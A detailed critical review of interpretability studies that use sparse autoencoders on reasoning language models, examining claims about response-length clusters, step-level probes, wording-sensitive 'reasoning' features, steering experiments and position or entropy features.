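Zhang and colleagues report that steps from long responses and steps from short ones activate features in different parts of the SAE's dictionary. Their evidence is one paragraph and a short appendix. This finding is more surprising than an SAE separating reflection steps from others, because reflection steps usually contain wording that identifies them, whereas a single step does not show how long the whole response is. For example, "So θ is π/2" could come from a response of 600 tokens or one of 12,000.

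### Sorting steps by the length of their response

Earlier studies without SAEs had found that activations differ between long and short responses, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the SAE's decoder directions would show the same difference. They reused their procedure for reflection and backtracking, but labelled each step by the length of the response it came from instead of using GPT-5's labels. They counted steps from responses under 1,000 tokens as short and steps from responses over 8,000 tokens as long, and excluded the rest. They then passed each group through the SAE, found the features most active on it, and marked those features' decoder directions on a UMAP plot.

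The features for short responses form a compact group on the plot, while those for long responses are more varied and spread out. The two groups separate weakly in the early layers, more clearly in the middle and late layers, and most clearly just before the output. The rescaled silhouette scores show roughly the same trend. Each layer needs its own SAE, so some of the change with depth may come from differences between the SAEs.

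Unequal numbers of steps may explain why one group is compact and the other dispersed. Zhang and colleagues measure a feature's activity by the largest value it reaches on any step in the group, and a larger group has more chances to produce a large value. If a specialised feature activates strongly on one step in a thousand, a group of 200 steps has an 18% chance of including such a step, and a group of 2,000 has an 86% chance. A response of over 8,000 tokens normally has many more steps than one of under 1,000, so unless short responses were far more common, the long group was larger and would have picked up more rare features, which could easily be scattered across the plot. The SAE also trained on these responses, so long ones may have supplied more of its training data and taken up more of its dictionary. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of steps in each group. Drawing the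 same number from each would remove the first problem, and balancing the SAE's training data would remove the second.

Excluding medium-length responses makes the contrast between short and long ones easier to see, but the plots would then look the same whether the model represents length as a continuous quantity or has two kinds of response, such as solving a problem directly and getting stuck on it. If length is continuous, responses of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens should activate features that lie somewhere between the two groups. If there are two kinds of response, medium-length responses should mostly resemble one group or the other.

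Response length also varies with other things, including how late in a response a step can come and how often the model reflects. The long-response features are probably not the same set as the reflection features, because only the reflection features form a compact cluster. But the two sets may overlap a good deal, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many features are in both.

### "Structural axis" and "implicit inductive bias"

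In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues write that "response length emerges as a structural axis influencing reasoning trajectories" and that this "highlights an implicit inductive bias in reasoning LLMs". Both claims are stronger than their description in the introduction of clusters "aligned with response length". In the abstract of the ICML version, they claim only that SAEs "capture structural properties such as response length".

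The word "influencing" implies causation, and testing that would require steering. Zhang and colleagues steered with vectors for reflection and confidence but report no such experiment for length, although they discuss length in their section on causal tests. They could have averaged the decoder directions of the long-response features, amplified the result during generation, and checked whether the responses grew longer. Reflection steering did produce a longer response, but that doesn't show that a direction for length exists, because additional checking uses more tokens either way.

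They also report no controls for other variables and no raw silhouette scores. A simple control would be to label responses "long" or "short" at random and repeat the analysis. Steps from one response share a topic and notation, so even random groups of responses might differ somewhat in which features are most active. The size of that difference would give a baseline for the length result.

The conclusion is about reasoning models, whereas the clusters are in an SAE's dictionary. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a few true directions, plus a little noise, and states that with enough data an SAE will recover those directions, apart from their order and scale. One condition is that the true directions must not be too similar. If k directions are active at once and μ is the highest cosine similarity between any two directions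 in the dictionary, the proof needs, even without noise,

```
(2k − 1)μ < 1
```

With two active directions, no pair may have a similarity above 1/3. With five, the limit is 1/9.

This condition is hard to reconcile with the clusters, since directions in a tight cluster have high cosine similarity by definition. The true directions are unobservable, so Zhang and colleagues checked the SAE's learned directions instead and concluded that the conditions hold. If the conditions do hold, the length clusters must be loose. With five features active at once and the two groups at right angles to each other, the silhouette score would be below 1/9, or about 0.11, when measured in the original space with distance defined as one minus the cosine. Such groups can still appear as separate clusters in a UMAP plot. Silhouette scores from the original space would therefore be especially helpful, because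 high scores would suggest that the theorem does not cover this dictionary, and low scores would suggest that length organises it only weakly.

### A step-level SAE that stores the length of each step

The step-level SAE of Yang and colleagues gives a much more precise result about length, though only for single steps. To test whether its sparse vector carries only what the current step adds, they encoded a step in its own context and decoded the vector in the context of a different problem. Three language models then rated how free the decoded text was of the original background. The average ratings were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5, which suggests that little background leaks into the vector. But the test was lenient, because they instructed the judges to rate even incoherent text highly if it did not repeat the background.

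The vector is also relatively dense. It has no more entries than the encoder's ordinary output, and on average 16% of them are active in the Llama version and 29% in the Qwen version, compared with about 0.1% in Galichin and colleagues' token-level SAE.

To find out what the vector contains, Yang and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict four properties of a step from it: whether the step is correct, whether it follows logically from earlier steps, how many tokens it has, and what its first token is. They compared the results with two token-level baselines. One used the SAE features of the step's last token, and the other used a transformer to combine the features of all its tokens. They also ran the probes on the encoder's dense output, before the layer that makes it sparse. In the table, correctness and logicality are accuracies in per cent, and the length error is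 in tokens. Lower is better for length and first token.

| Input to the probe | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Length error, GSM8K | Length error, MATH-500 | First-token perplexity, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive guess) | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 103.5 | 49.2 |
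| Token-level SAE, all tokens | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 61.6 | 18.6 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Dense output, Qwen | 72.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 22.7 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Dense output, Llama | 73.4 | 79.1 | 63.4 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 |

A perplexity of 61 means that the probe's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 61 equally likely tokens. The step-level features reduce this to about three or four on GSM8K and to less than two on MATH-500. For step length, the naive guess is always the average, so its error reflects how much step lengths vary. If the errors are root-mean-square errors, as the paper's first figure labels them, the step-level features account for more than 99% of the variance in step length on GSM8K, while the better token-level baseline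 accounts for about 15%.

The training task largely explains why the vector stores a step's length and first token so well. The decoder is trained to reproduce the step word for word, which includes stopping in the right place. While predicting each token in training, it also sees the correct tokens that come before it in the step. The first token has none before it, so the decoder can draw only on the vector and the earlier steps. Yang and colleagues also measure length by counting the tokens in the text that their decoder writes from the vector, so the vector helps to produce the length that the probe then predicts from it.

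The token-level baselines are probably weaker than they need to be. The version that uses all the tokens receives one set of features per token, so the length of the step equals the number of sets, yet its length prediction is still off by 25.8 tokens. It also receives the first token's features, but on GSM8K it identifies that token no better than the naive guess. The inputs must contain this information in some form, so the fault is probably in how the added transformer combines them.

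A single matrix, an offset and a ReLU turn the dense output into the sparse vector, so the sparse vector can't contain any information about the step that the dense output lacks. Yet the Qwen probe's error is 22.7 tokens with the dense output and 2.1 with the sparse vector. A probe's score measures how easily a small network can extract a property, so a poor score does not show that the property is absent. Similarly, weak separation in the early layers in Zhang and colleagues' length analysis need not mean that the activations there contain no information about length.

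Yang and colleagues' conference slides call the step-level information "linearly decodable", but the paper describes the probes as three-layer networks, which can combine features nonlinearly. Decoding the information "easily" with such probes does not show that it can be decoded linearly.

The gains are much smaller for correctness and logicality, the two properties most closely related to reasoning. The features encode the form of a step almost perfectly but these two properties only moderately well. On GSM8K, the best step-level features are only ten points more accurate than calling every step correct. Their advantage over token-level features is clearest for logicality, at 76.6% compared with 67.4%. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for both properties on MATH-500, so those probes predict its judgement. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues checked the numbers in each step symbolically, which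 makes the labels more trustworthy.

The information about quality is still useful. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and gave more weight to those whose steps the probe rated as likely to be correct. This raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% with an ordinary majority vote to 19.4%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 46.2% to 46.8%. The one reasoning model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved one more problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and did not improve on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

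### Information from before and after the text

From these results, Yang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language models "at least partly know about these properties during generation". In the introduction they go further, claiming that a model has some awareness of whether a step is correct before writing it.

The probes can't support either conclusion, because the encoder has already read the finished step. The encoder is also a different network from the model whose knowledge is in question. It starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, and training adapts it to compress steps. GPT-4 helped write much of the GSM8K training text, so many of those steps are not the small models' own output.

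A fair test has to use activations from before the text in question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RISE, ran such a test for correctness in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They divided traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer would be correct. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway, 74% just before the end, and 79% at its peak. Some information about correctness is available early, as Yang and colleagues supposed, but the early signal could partly reflect how hard the problem looks. Since most intermediate answers in such datasets are correct, 65% may also be less impressive than it sounds.

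The same group found that a comparable probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained for long reasoning. Yang and colleagues' small models also lack this training, so the result for the distilled model is weak evidence about them.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used activations at the break between two paragraphs to predict an embedding of the next paragraph, a vector that summarises its meaning, and then turned that embedding back into text. The resulting text had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph. A model given only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, one given no text scored 0.20, and one given all the preceding text scored 0.82. The activations at the break therefore carry roughly as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens do.

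Whole responses were harder to recover. Activations just after the prompt usually revealed the general subject, which is largely clear from the prompt itself, but they revealed even minimal detail only 24% of the time. The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that is not a reasoning model, and did not measure length.

*LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions about length, distinguishes planning a response's length from keeping a running count. Its probes predict the final length from activations at the first generated token, where a correct prediction suggests a plan, and at the last, where a running count would be enough. The count is present from layer 2, while the planning signal appears mainly in deeper layers, from around layer 10. Zhang and colleagues' length clusters, which are weak in early layers and clearer later, look more like the planning signal.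 This is only a hint, since a probe can detect a count that has little effect on how the decoder directions are arranged. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, also report that simple probes can predict response length from the prompt's activations, without an SAE.

Zhang and colleagues' activations are better suited to this question than Yang and colleagues' vectors. Each activation is taken at the end of a step, and a transformer attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so activations from early steps are not computed from the rest of the response. If the length groups appeared in the first few steps alone, they would have to reflect either the problem or some prediction about the response. Zhang and colleagues pool early and late steps, so their clusters can't show whether the groups appear that early.

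## The view that the features detect wording, not reasoning

Zhang and colleagues label features by the kind of text that activates them, as do Galichin and colleagues. But such texts may also share something else, most likely their wording. Ma and colleagues argue that the features usually detect this wording rather than reasoning. They give a mathematical reason to expect this, then test whether candidate features track reasoning or only the phrases that accompany it. None of the candidates they examined in full passed the test for tracking reasoning.

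### A fixed cue and a varied remainder

The mathematical argument begins with a simplified picture of a model's activations during reasoning. Each activation has two parts:

```
h = a·v₁ + b·g
```

Here v₁ is the direction for a verbal cue that appears in most reasoning traces, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and how the problem breaks into steps. Ma and colleagues treat g as random noise spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to each other. The average squared length of g is 1, so the varied part, bg, has an average energy (squared length) of b² in total, but only b²/(k − 1) in each direction.

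They then assume that the SAE has already learned all k directions perfectly. With an L1 penalty of λ, the best code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses little. The varied part consists of many small ones, and most of them may vanish. The theorem limits how much of its energy survives on average:

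```
energy kept ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u,    with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)
```

The quantity u is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical size of one coordinate in the varied part.

With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1. If the varied part covers 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1, so u = 1 and at most 48% of the energy remains. With 900 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.033, so u = 3 and at most 0.3% remains. A cue of strength 1 shrinks to 0.9 in both cases. The exact formula in the proof gives lower values than these bounds, 15% and 0.04%.

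A second theorem covers TopK, where the fraction kept is at most

```
K/(k − 1) · (2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)
```

This is 19% for K = 10 and 900 directions. The constraint is much weaker when more features are active. With K = 85, about the average number of active features in Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the formula gives more than 100% unless the varied part covers more than about 1,500 directions.

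Both theorems show that a sparse code favours what stays constant over what varies, but they don't show that the constant part must be wording. In the model, v₁ is defined as a verbal cue, and the reasoning is defined as having no constant part. If a language model instead had one direction that was active whenever it expressed doubt about a result, whatever the phrasing, that direction would also be a single large coordinate. An L1 penalty would preserve it just as well as a direction for the word "wait". Ma and colleagues describe the value of their theory as "motivational", so their case depends on the experiments.

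### Three criteria and a list of candidates

They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** its activation changes little when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words but keeps the logic.

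Wang and colleagues illustrate the last two with a pair of sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue, "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue but doesn't express backtracking. A backtracking feature should activate on the first sentence but not the second.

Ma and colleagues used contrastive selection to find candidate features. They took 1,000 passages from reasoning traces and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers, and limited each passage to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. The reasoning passages came either from s1K-1.1, which contains hard mathematics problems with traces by Gemini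 and DeepSeek-R1, or from General Inquiry, which contains questions on science, everyday decisions and other subjects.

The 14 main configurations cover three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and layer 19 of the distilled Llama model, each with both sets of reasoning passages. The appendices add eight more, which cover Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma 2 models and two other ways of ranking features. Of the six models, only the distilled Llama model was trained in long reasoning, and its SAE is the one that Galichin and colleagues built.

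The candidate features depended heavily on the source of the reasoning passages. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics also ranked in the top 100 for general questions. This overlap is far larger than chance would produce. However, a general reasoning feature should appear in both lists, so most candidates probably reflect the style of one dataset.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

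The first test checks whether a few words are enough to activate a candidate feature. For each feature, the team found the tokens in the reasoning passages on which it was most active and inserted some of them into passages from the Pile. For instance, they placed three tokens at the start, scattered three through the text, or added two two-token phrases. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a passage. The team tried eight such methods on each feature and counted only the strongest effect.

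The team classed a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. They called the remaining features "context-dependent" and ran a second test on them, in which a language model wrote counterexamples. If a configuration had more than 20 such features, they tested 20 chosen at random. The table shows the results of both tests for the main configurations. The four effect columns give the number of features out of 100.

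| SAE and reasoning passages | Large effect | Medium | Small | Context-dependent | Examined with counterexamples | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| Distilled Llama, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, mathematics | 23–66 | 6–16 | 14–21 | 10–55 | 91 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, general | 29–47 | 8–16 | 15–25 | 17–44 | 117 | 0 |

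In the distilled Llama model, 77% of the mathematics candidates and 59% of the general ones responded to inserted tokens. The range was 45% to 90% across the main configurations, and 43% to 96% with the appendices included. These totals include small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature detects words. Counting only large effects, the range was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the Gemma 2 models.

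For the distilled model, Ma and colleagues did not directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected with ReasonScore and manual inspection. They used the same SAE but chose their own 100 candidate features from it, which may not include all 46.

A comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned to make the distilled model, is more informative. The candidate features in Llama-3.1-8B separated reasoning passages from ordinary ones more sharply, with an average Cohen's d of 0.85 for mathematics and 1.02 for general questions, compared with 0.68 and 0.78 in the distilled model. The comparison is rough because the two SAEs come from different teams and different layers. Still, if contrastive selection found the mechanisms of long reasoning, one would expect the reasoning model to have the stronger candidates.

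The insertion test has weaknesses. It compares altered passages with untouched ones, not with passages that contain three random words, so the features may be responding partly to the disruption. In one Gemma 3 configuration, the most effective method for 70% of features was placing the tokens at the start of the text, where activations are often unusual. In the same configuration, inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning passages, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 for reasoning passages.

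A feature that represents doubt might also respond to the word "wait". In reasoning traces, a reconsideration usually follows the word, so a model trained on many traces could briefly enter the state that precedes reconsideration when "wait" appears in the middle of a news article. This makes the counterexample test more important, because it also checks whether a feature stays active when the wording changes but the reasoning remains.

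### Counterexamples written by a language model

For each context-dependent feature, Gemini 3 Pro received the tokens and passages that activated it most and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages with the pattern removed. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted against it if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three passages without reasoning and three paraphrases had counted against the feature. Gemini also made the final judgment on each feature.

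It judged none of the 248 features in the main configurations to be genuine, and rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Seven of the other 12 rejections were of features from the SAE of Galichin and colleagues, six of them on mathematics. The verdicts were least certain, then, for the one model trained to reason at length. The appendices report another 126 rejections, though some are probably of features already counted.

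The published examples come from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and some are convincing. Feature 4010 detected the phrase "First, I need to", although it had appeared to respond to planning. It was equally active whether the writer needed to solve a problem or wipe crumbs off a table. It was inactive when a passage about dividing nine cookies among three friends was paraphrased without the phrase.

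Other examples are less clear. To refute feature 4510, Gemini wrote a supposedly non-reasoning passage about a prisoner who must hide before the guards return and reach a ventilation shaft to stay alive. Another, for feature 14872, describes someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Both passages involve planning, so a planning feature arguably should activate on them. They count as false positives only if reasoning excludes solving practical problems.

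Some of the paraphrases lose the reasoning along with the wording. In one original, the writer recalls that 7 times 8 is a standard multiplication fact and considers breaking it down if memory fails. The paraphrase explains that multiplication is repeated addition, which keeps the subject but no longer shows anyone working through a problem. Ma and colleagues don't report having human readers check whether the paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

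The 64-token limit may also have kept the most interesting behaviour out of the tests. According to the paper's appendix, inputs were truncated to 64 tokens. If that means the first 64, the passages show the start of each trace, where a model restates the problem and sets out a plan, and seldom reach the point where it rechecks a result. The published examples are consistent with this. All 20 features concern planning phrases, sequence words or vocabulary, and Gemini interpreted none as a detector of reflection or backtracking. These examples come from an instruction-tuned model on general questions, so other configurations may differ, but they are a poor test of claims about features for reflection.

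### Whether an ordinary feature would pass

A result of zero out of 248 is informative only if some feature could have passed. Researchers usually check this with a positive control, which here would mean running the same procedure on a feature already accepted as representing a concept. Ma and colleagues include no such control in the main text or the appendices, so their tests might reject most features of any kind.

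*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides a partial substitute. For features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a language model wrote ten new texts resembling those that activate a given feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Human ratings confirmed that the low scores were due to the features rather than poorly matched texts. Readers who did not know which texts were which rated 79% of the texts that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a set of real examples.

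Even a good feature, then, sometimes misses text that it should detect, and the counterexample test barely allows for this. Suppose a feature activates on 90% of suitable texts. The test allows up to 50 paraphrases and requires only three misses, so the feature will reach three misses 89% of the time if misses are independent. The process stops early only if the feature also produces three false positives, but the calculation shows that a failure means little if it takes all ten rounds.

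Most of the candidates failed much sooner, however. The paper gives the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two rounds, or at most ten paraphrases. A feature with 90% sensitivity would miss at least three of ten only 7% of the time. Gemini's paraphrases were a harder test than the texts that Tian and colleagues used, because Gemini wrote them to avoid the pattern it had identified. Even so, the candidates probably depended much more on particular wording than ordinary interpretable features do. Three of the 153 reached the ten-round limit, so the claim that every feature had systematic counterexamples is slightly too strong.

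The span-level SAE of Wang and colleagues still found most backtracking passages without their cue words, which shows that a feature can pass this kind of test. Wang and colleagues had fixed their features and activation cutoffs in advance, and did not aim the rewritten passages at any feature's weaknesses. One of the token-level SAEs had the best recall on the original reasoning passages but missed nearly all the backtracking once the cues were gone. This supports Ma and colleagues on token-level features, with a fairer test and a different model. The span-level SAE used the same layer, so its success also shows that the model's activations contained information about backtracking that did not depend on the cue words.

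Reasoning may therefore be present in the activations but spread over many token-level features, none of which tracks it alone. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule this out, nor do they rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning. Their theory gives reason to expect the first possibility, since it places the varied part of reasoning in many small coordinates. Their conclusion is about attaching a label such as "reflection" to a single feature.

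The choice of contrast text may have made that practice look worse than it is. Passages from the Pile differ from mathematics traces in subject, notation, tone and use of "I", so a ranking by Cohen's d will favour features for any of these. Zhang and colleagues compare reflective steps with other steps from the same model's responses, which removes many of these differences. A closer contrast can still mislead. According to *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), an ordinary text classifier could match SAE features at telling good solutions from bad ones, largely because good solutions were more complete.

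### A feature's trigger and its effect

If many of these features only detect words, it may seem odd that steering with them changes how a model reasons. Ma and colleagues ran a small steering experiment of their own, on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They amplified each of the top three candidates from layer 22, with the same formula and dose that Galichin and colleagues had used:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
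|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these results as "minimal changes", which is hard to accept when the model lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers on GPQA with feature 1053. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The most likely explanation is that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model. Without a comparison to unrelated features, the experiment provides little evidence about what these three represent. It also doesn't contradict the accuracy gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, because they used a different model and different features.

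Steering with a feature can work even if the feature detects only wording, because each feature has two separate vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream and the decoder vector as writing to it. The encoder vector therefore determines what activates the feature, the decoder vector determines the feature's effect, and the two need not have the same meaning.

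In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers have encoder vectors that match a coherent group of input words, but such features become very rare after the first third of the model. Features whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of output words are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of the final layer. Liu and Deng confirmed the effects by switching features off. Switching off a feature with a coherent group of words changed the predicted word's score more than switching off a similar-sized feature without one in at least 88% of comparisons at every layer tested, both in this model and in Gemma 2 9B.

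Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, 2026) measured how often a feature's trigger and effect differ in meaning. They built an automated agent that describes what activates a feature, then amplifies the feature and describes which next words become more likely. Of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, 215 had reliable descriptions of both. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these. For 63.7%, the trigger and effect were different but related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. The remaining 7% had no evident connection between trigger and effect, as with a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

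The combined figure of 70.7% depends on how one distinguishes the same concept from a related one. A language model assigned the categories and the researchers reviewed them, but when two people independently classified 40 features, they agreed on only 70% of them. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has no reasoning training. Even so, the figures are a strong reason not to infer what a feature does from what activates it.

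A feature could therefore activate on the word "wait" and make words that begin a new attempt at the problem more likely. Such a feature would fail the insertion test, because the word alone activates it, but it would still be part of how the model backtracks. Ma and colleagues suggest a simpler feature, which detects "wait" and also makes the model write it more often. The word then has its usual effect on the text that follows. The correction experiment by Fang and colleagues gives this some support, since adding "wait" without steering was enough to correct a good share of the Llama model's errors on MATH-500.

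Steering and counterexamples test different vectors of a feature. A steering experiment adds the decoder direction whether or not the feature would have activated there, so it shows the effect of that direction but almost nothing about what activates the feature. Inserting words or paraphrasing the text tests what activates the feature, without showing its effect. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore treats the steering results and the falsification results as answers to different questions. It recommends paraphrases and inserted cues for testing a feature's label, and controlled reasoning tasks for testing whether the feature takes part in a computation.

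The criticism affects some studies more than others. Galichin and colleagues select features by what activates them and describe them as features for uncertainty or reflection, so sensitivity to wording directly weakens those descriptions. Fang and colleagues select features by their effects, and these features would remain useful for control even if each were activated by a single word. Their further claim that the features encode reasoning strategies would also need evidence about what activates the features.

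## Do the length clusters survive controls for position, difficulty and format?

An SAE feature that tracks only position can look like a feature for long responses. No short response in Zhang and colleagues' analysis reaches token 1,000, but in an 8,000-token response with evenly spaced steps, seven in eight steps come after that point. A feature that activated on every step after token 1,000 and on nothing else would therefore be active on most steps of the long response and on no step of any short one.

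Comparing only the steps from the first 1,000 tokens would separate the two possibilities. With one step every 40 tokens, an 800-token response has 20 steps and an 8,000-token response has 200, of which 25 fall in the first 1,000 tokens. The table shows how many steps would activate each kind of feature:

| Feature | Short response | Long response | Long response, first 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
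| Tracks position | 0 of 20 | 175 of 200 | 0 of 25 |
| Tracks response length | 0 of 20 | 200 of 200 | 25 of 25 |

The window should be narrower. An 800-token response contains a whole solution, including the final answer, while the first 1,000 tokens of a long response contain only its opening, so a feature for stating the answer would still differ between the two groups. Comparing only the first 200 or 300 tokens would avoid most of this problem.

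Zhang and colleagues report no controls for position, problem difficulty or response format, so it is an open question whether their length clusters would survive them. Difficulty and format both tend to change with length. Other studies give some idea of how much each of the three factors could explain.

### Features that track position

SAEs do learn position features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined "dense" features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Most of their analysis uses SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from the public collection *Gemma Scope* (2024). Their results suggest that dense features reflect something in the model, rather than being a by-product of SAE training, as some researchers had suspected. When the team removed the dense features' directions from the activations at one layer and trained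 a new SAE on what remained, the new SAE learned very few dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

To find features that track position, the team ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. At every token, they measured how far the activation extended along each feature's decoder direction. They compared this with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. They counted a feature as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

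The cutoff of 0.4 is fairly loose, since position accounts for only 16% of the variation in the ranks at that level, but the features that passed it stood out clearly from the rest. Features for position within a sentence or paragraph were common only before layer 10, while features for distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model.

The geometry of these features also hints that position could explain the length clusters. Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of a line. If the line represented position, one feature would be active early in a text and the other late. UMAP based on cosine similarity would tend to place them far apart, as it does the short-response and long-response features. However, Zhang and colleagues found groups of features,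 which a single pair would not explain.

The main limitation of this evidence is that the texts stop at 1,024 tokens, almost exactly where Zhang and colleagues' short group ends. The study therefore can't show that any feature keeps tracking position from token 1,000 to token 8,000. Gemma 2 2B also wasn't trained on long reasoning.

Position might also explain why the long-response features are more scattered. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct later tokens less accurately, and suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. If so, the late steps of any long text would draw on a wider range of features. *Gemma Scope* gives this less support. Reconstruction error for SAEs on attention layer outputs rose with position but was nearly flat after 100 tokens, while error for those on MLP layer outputs peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly.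 If the residual stream behaves similarly, token 8,000 should be little harder to reconstruct than token 1,000.

### Whether position fits the pattern across layers

Features for distance from the start of the text appear in all layers of Gemma 2 2B, whereas the length groups are only weakly separate in the early layers of Zhang and colleagues' model. A defender of the length view can argue that if position produced the groups, they should be clearly separate in the early layers too.

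This reply depends on position being about equally easy to detect at every depth. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, a study that did not use SAEs. They prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including the distilled reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues studied, to label their steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They then trained linear classifiers on the activations just before each label to tell each step number from the others.

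Accuracy in identifying step 1 was above 99% at every layer. For step 5, accuracy at the first layer ranged from 58% in the base model to 77% in the reasoning model, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the later steps overlapped heavily in the early layers and separated in the deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern for response length.

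Numbered steps may exaggerate the effect, because a model has to keep count to write the next label. But the classifiers also worked on solutions without such labels, with accuracy above 84% at the best layer, compared with 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled step numbers. A more serious limitation is that these solutions had only about five steps, so the result may not extend to traces with hundreds. Even so, it shows that the pattern across layers does not rule out position as an explanation.

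### Features that regulate entropy

The study of dense features also bears on Zhang and colleagues' confidence directions, which they found by minimising the entropy of the next token. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified features with more than a fifth of their encoder vector, by the team's measure, in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score. These made up about 0.4% of the layer's features but 40% of its dense features. Removing one pair of them lowered the model's output entropy, and some changed entropy far more than randomly chosen features did.

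These features probably work through the normalisation step before the output, which divides the activation by its overall size. A large component in an otherwise unused direction therefore shrinks all the token scores by the same factor. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. Halving the scores to 2 and 0 lowers this to 88% and raises the entropy from 0.09 to 0.37, without changing the order of the tokens. When the team held the normalisation factor fixed, removing the features had much less effect on entropy, as we would expect if they work this way.

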